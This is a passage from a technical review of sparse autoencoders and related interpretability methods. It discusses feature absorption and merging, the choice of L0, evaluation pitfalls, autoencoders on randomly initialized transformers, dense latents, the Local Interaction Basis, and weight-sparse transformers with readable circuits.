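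### How sparsity splits and merges features

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, illustrates one problem with pigs and mammals. Suppose a network represents "mammal" by a direction m and "pig" by a direction p, at right angles and each of length 1. Since every pig is a mammal, the activation is m for other mammals and m + p for pigs. Two dictionaries reproduce both cases exactly:

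| Dictionary | Active on other mammals | Active on pigs | Sum of strengths on pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features | m | m and p | 2 |
| Absorbed features | m | one latent along m + p | 1.41 |

The second dictionary is sparser, so training favors it. But its first latent now means "mammal except pig", and its second combines both concepts. Researchers call this feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that training also favors partial absorption, because greater absorption steadily lowers the sparsity penalty while reconstruction stays perfect, as long as the more specific concept sometimes occurs. The resulting latents can be misleading. In an example from *SAEBench*, a latent for tokens that start with S fires on 95 percent of them but misses an arbitrary 5 percent, which other latents have absorbed.

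A limit on active latents can also make an autoencoder merge concepts that often occur together. Suppose 40 of 100 activations contain both "thunder" and "lightning", 10 contain only "thunder", 10 contain only "lightning", and 40 contain neither. The two directions again have length 1 and are at right angles. If the autoencoder may use only one latent at a time, a dictionary of the two true directions must omit one concept in each of the 40 joint cases, for a total squared error of 40. A single latent halfway between the two directions reproduces the joint cases exactly and has a squared error of 0.5 in each of the 20 cases with only one concept, for a total of 10. The dictionary with the merged latent is therefore just as sparse as the true one and has a quarter of its error.

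### Setting L0 too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that even a slightly wrong limit can cause merging. They generated activations from five orthogonal features, with two active on average, and made the first feature more likely to occur when any of the others did. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They started another at the correct solution but trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and its latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the correlation was negative, the latents gained a negative component instead.

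A larger test used 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. The autoencoder recovered the true features with an L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. The mean squared error at an L0 of 5 was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an autoencoder built from the true features with the same L0.

Researchers usually compare autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, a standard that would have led them to reject the correct autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. This is strong evidence against maximizing sparsity.

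For a real language model, nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the latents' directions are, because latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small language models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Autoencoders near that point were also the best at identifying concepts in a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

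The method is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one, since one of the curves for Gemma was almost flat over a wide range. There may also be no single best L0, because at an L0 of 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to become cleaner while others mixed more features.

### Good reconstructions from wrong features

An autoencoder with the correct L0 can still learn the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. So many directions can't all be at right angles to each other, which makes this task harder than the one with 50 features. The researchers gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

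When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

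TopK's success in the first case shows that the features were recoverable, so the other autoencoders' failures were specific to those methods. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the softer limits in those autoencoders allowed more alternative solutions. A sparse sum can explain most of the variance even when most of its parts are wrong. Zhang and colleagues' salient interactions fit much better, with an R² of 0.997, and an interaction can't shift towards a neighbouring direction. The closest parallel is that the search for an AND-OR split can move an effect from "green" to the pair "green hand" without changing the fit.

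Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual quality measures can detect such failures in a real model. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values. One version, with a "soft-frozen" decoder, came close to the ordinary autoencoders on every measure. It explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the ordinary autoencoders. It scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 for how well short descriptions predicted when its latents were active, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for identifying concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for changing one fact in the model without disturbing others.

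But this soft-frozen version was far from random, because its latents could still learn a great deal. Their directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees. A latent rotated that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

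Completely frozen directions are a fairer test. They did worse on two of the measures, explaining 58 percent of the variance and scoring about 0.6 for changing facts. But at one setting they identified concepts as well as the trained directions did, with both scoring 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders rather than a verdict against the method.

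### Networks with random weights

If sparse, readable latents come from learning, an untrained network shouldn't have them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their paper is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*; an earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

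They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so a word no longer had a consistent representation. This control, rather than the randomized models, resembles the StyleGAN test with random features.

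For each autoencoder, another language model described 100 latents from examples of text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether the researchers had marked the right tokens in other examples. In many settings, trained and randomized models had similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomized models' scores was wider for the smallest model than for the largest.

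The main experiments used TopK autoencoders with 32 latents per token for every model, so sparsity couldn't distinguish the models. The experiments instead compared how well 32 latents could reconstruct the activations and how readable the latents were. On these measures, too, the randomized models were generally closer to the trained ones than to the control.

This may be because a random linear layer preserves sparsity that was already in the text. If a token's embedding is a sparse sum of directions, x = Σ z_j f_j, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = Σ z_j (W f_j), which has the same few strengths z_j and new directions. Real layers aren't linear, but Heap and colleagues found that small random networks could even make their inputs easier to describe sparsely. They leave open whether this effect or the preservation of existing sparsity matters more.

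The latents from randomized models were simpler, however. Many responded to a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, where some latents responded to many different words that still fitted one description. In randomized models it didn't increase. The researchers therefore leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in a trained model, and claim only that average readability scores can't show it.

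Heap and colleagues note that earlier comparisons had favoured trained models over random ones. In one study, readability scores distinguished trained from random single-layer models. In another, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because individual words are both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

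### Latents that are active much of the time

Most latents in a sparse autoencoder are active on few tokens, but some are active on 10 to 50 percent of them. Researchers call these latents dense, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them. In the interaction papers, density instead means that one input has many non-negligible components. Twenty latents that are each active on half of all tokens add only ten to L0, the average number of latents active per token.

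Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an accident of training. They trained an autoencoder on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new one had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense ones appeared again. The density therefore comes from the model's activations, though this test doesn't show that the model uses those dense directions.

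Many of the dense latents formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is rarely zero, one of the two is almost always active. Some dense latents tracked one such quantity, a token's position in a sentence. Others raised or lowered the probability of all next tokens that start with a particular letter.

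The best evidence that dense latents serve a function comes from interventions. Removing the direction of one pair of these latents lowered the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, making them more confident. The effect shrank when the researchers held constant the factor by which the model rescales its activations. The direction therefore appears to control the model's confidence through this rescaling.

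Other pairs seemed to record which of a passage's topics was currently active. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of a pair, let the model continue the passage, and asked another AI model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the most successful pairs, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other passages. A latent like this has no fixed meaning, so a single description of it would mislead even if the model relies on it.

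Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their paper's title is therefore too general. But the latents they did explain show that density is not always noise, at least for latents.

### Sparse connections between features

A network with few active features can still be hard to follow if each one affects thousands of others in the next layer. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, therefore looked for features with few connections. Their "interactions" are the effects of one layer's features on the next layer's, and are unrelated to Harsanyi dividends.

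The method starts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then measures how sensitive the next layer's features are to each direction, rotates the directions to line up with the strongest effects, and drops any direction that has no effect. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it never produces more features than the layer has dimensions.

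To measure sparsity, Bushnaq and colleagues removed as many edges as they could, weakest first, without reducing performance by more than a set amount. In every layer of all five small networks trained on CIFAR-10, the new basis needed fewer edges than principal components did. In one network, about 25 edges between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In each layer, one direction carried most of the distinction between animals and vehicles, which principal components spread over several directions. However, these networks classified fewer than half of the pictures correctly, so what they did may have been easy to describe because they had learned so little of the task.

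Results for small transformers that added numbers were mixed. In GPT2-small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 percent of the edges in either basis, and the new basis had at most a slight advantage. They allowed the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of its prediction error, to rise by up to 0.1, which they consider a relatively large increase. If two neighbouring layers each had 768 features, the width of GPT2-small, 5 percent of the edges would still be about 29,000. Apart from a few that tracked a token's position, the features weren't particularly easy to interpret. The researchers concluded that the current form of the method isn't applicable to large language models.

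Later researchers have tried other ways to make the computation sparse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, mention autoencoders trained so that few latents at one point in the network affect each latent at the next. They also mention two methods, both of which Bushnaq worked on, that split a network's weights into a sum of simple components.

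### Transformers with few non-zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built sparsity into the model itself. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so training is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

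The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when each part of the network outside it was replaced with that part's average activation. On average, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

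The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient and necessary for the tasks. The model could still do the tasks with everything outside the circuits fixed at its average value, and removing only the circuits severely impaired performance.

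For another task, the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one or two closing brackets, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. A very long nested list should dilute the average enough that the model closes it with only one bracket. The complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than the explanation's sparsity or readability.

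The researchers chose the three circuits they studied in detail because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The researchers also warn that replacing parts with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

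A sparse model is also a different network from the ordinary one it is meant to explain. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of an existing model. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark as expected. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

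*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. The paper also concludes that a large fraction of all parameters can be explained, but this total includes the zero weights, which it counts as trivially interpretable. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, the total would be at least 99.9 percent even if none of the non-zero weights could be explained, so only the result for non-zero weights is informative.

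### Sparse weights and dense interactions

Sparse weights don't guarantee few non-zero interactions. For example, a simplified version of the bracket circuit could output 1 when at least five of ten brackets are visible and 0 otherwise. It would need only a few weights to compute an average and apply a threshold. But its output would have 638 non-zero AND interactions, one for every set of five or more brackets, and 386 non-zero OR interactions.

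This restriction on the weights is also not necessary for a sparse set of interactions. Zhang's group found a few dozen salient interactions in ordinary language models trained without it.

Researchers could learn more by computing interaction values for a weight-sparse model whose circuit they already know. In the quotation-mark task, the circuit implies that the choice between a single and a double closing mark should depend almost entirely on the opening mark, so the AND formula should give one large interaction of order one. If the search for sparse interactions returned something else, researchers could check it against the known circuit, which they can't do for ordinary models.
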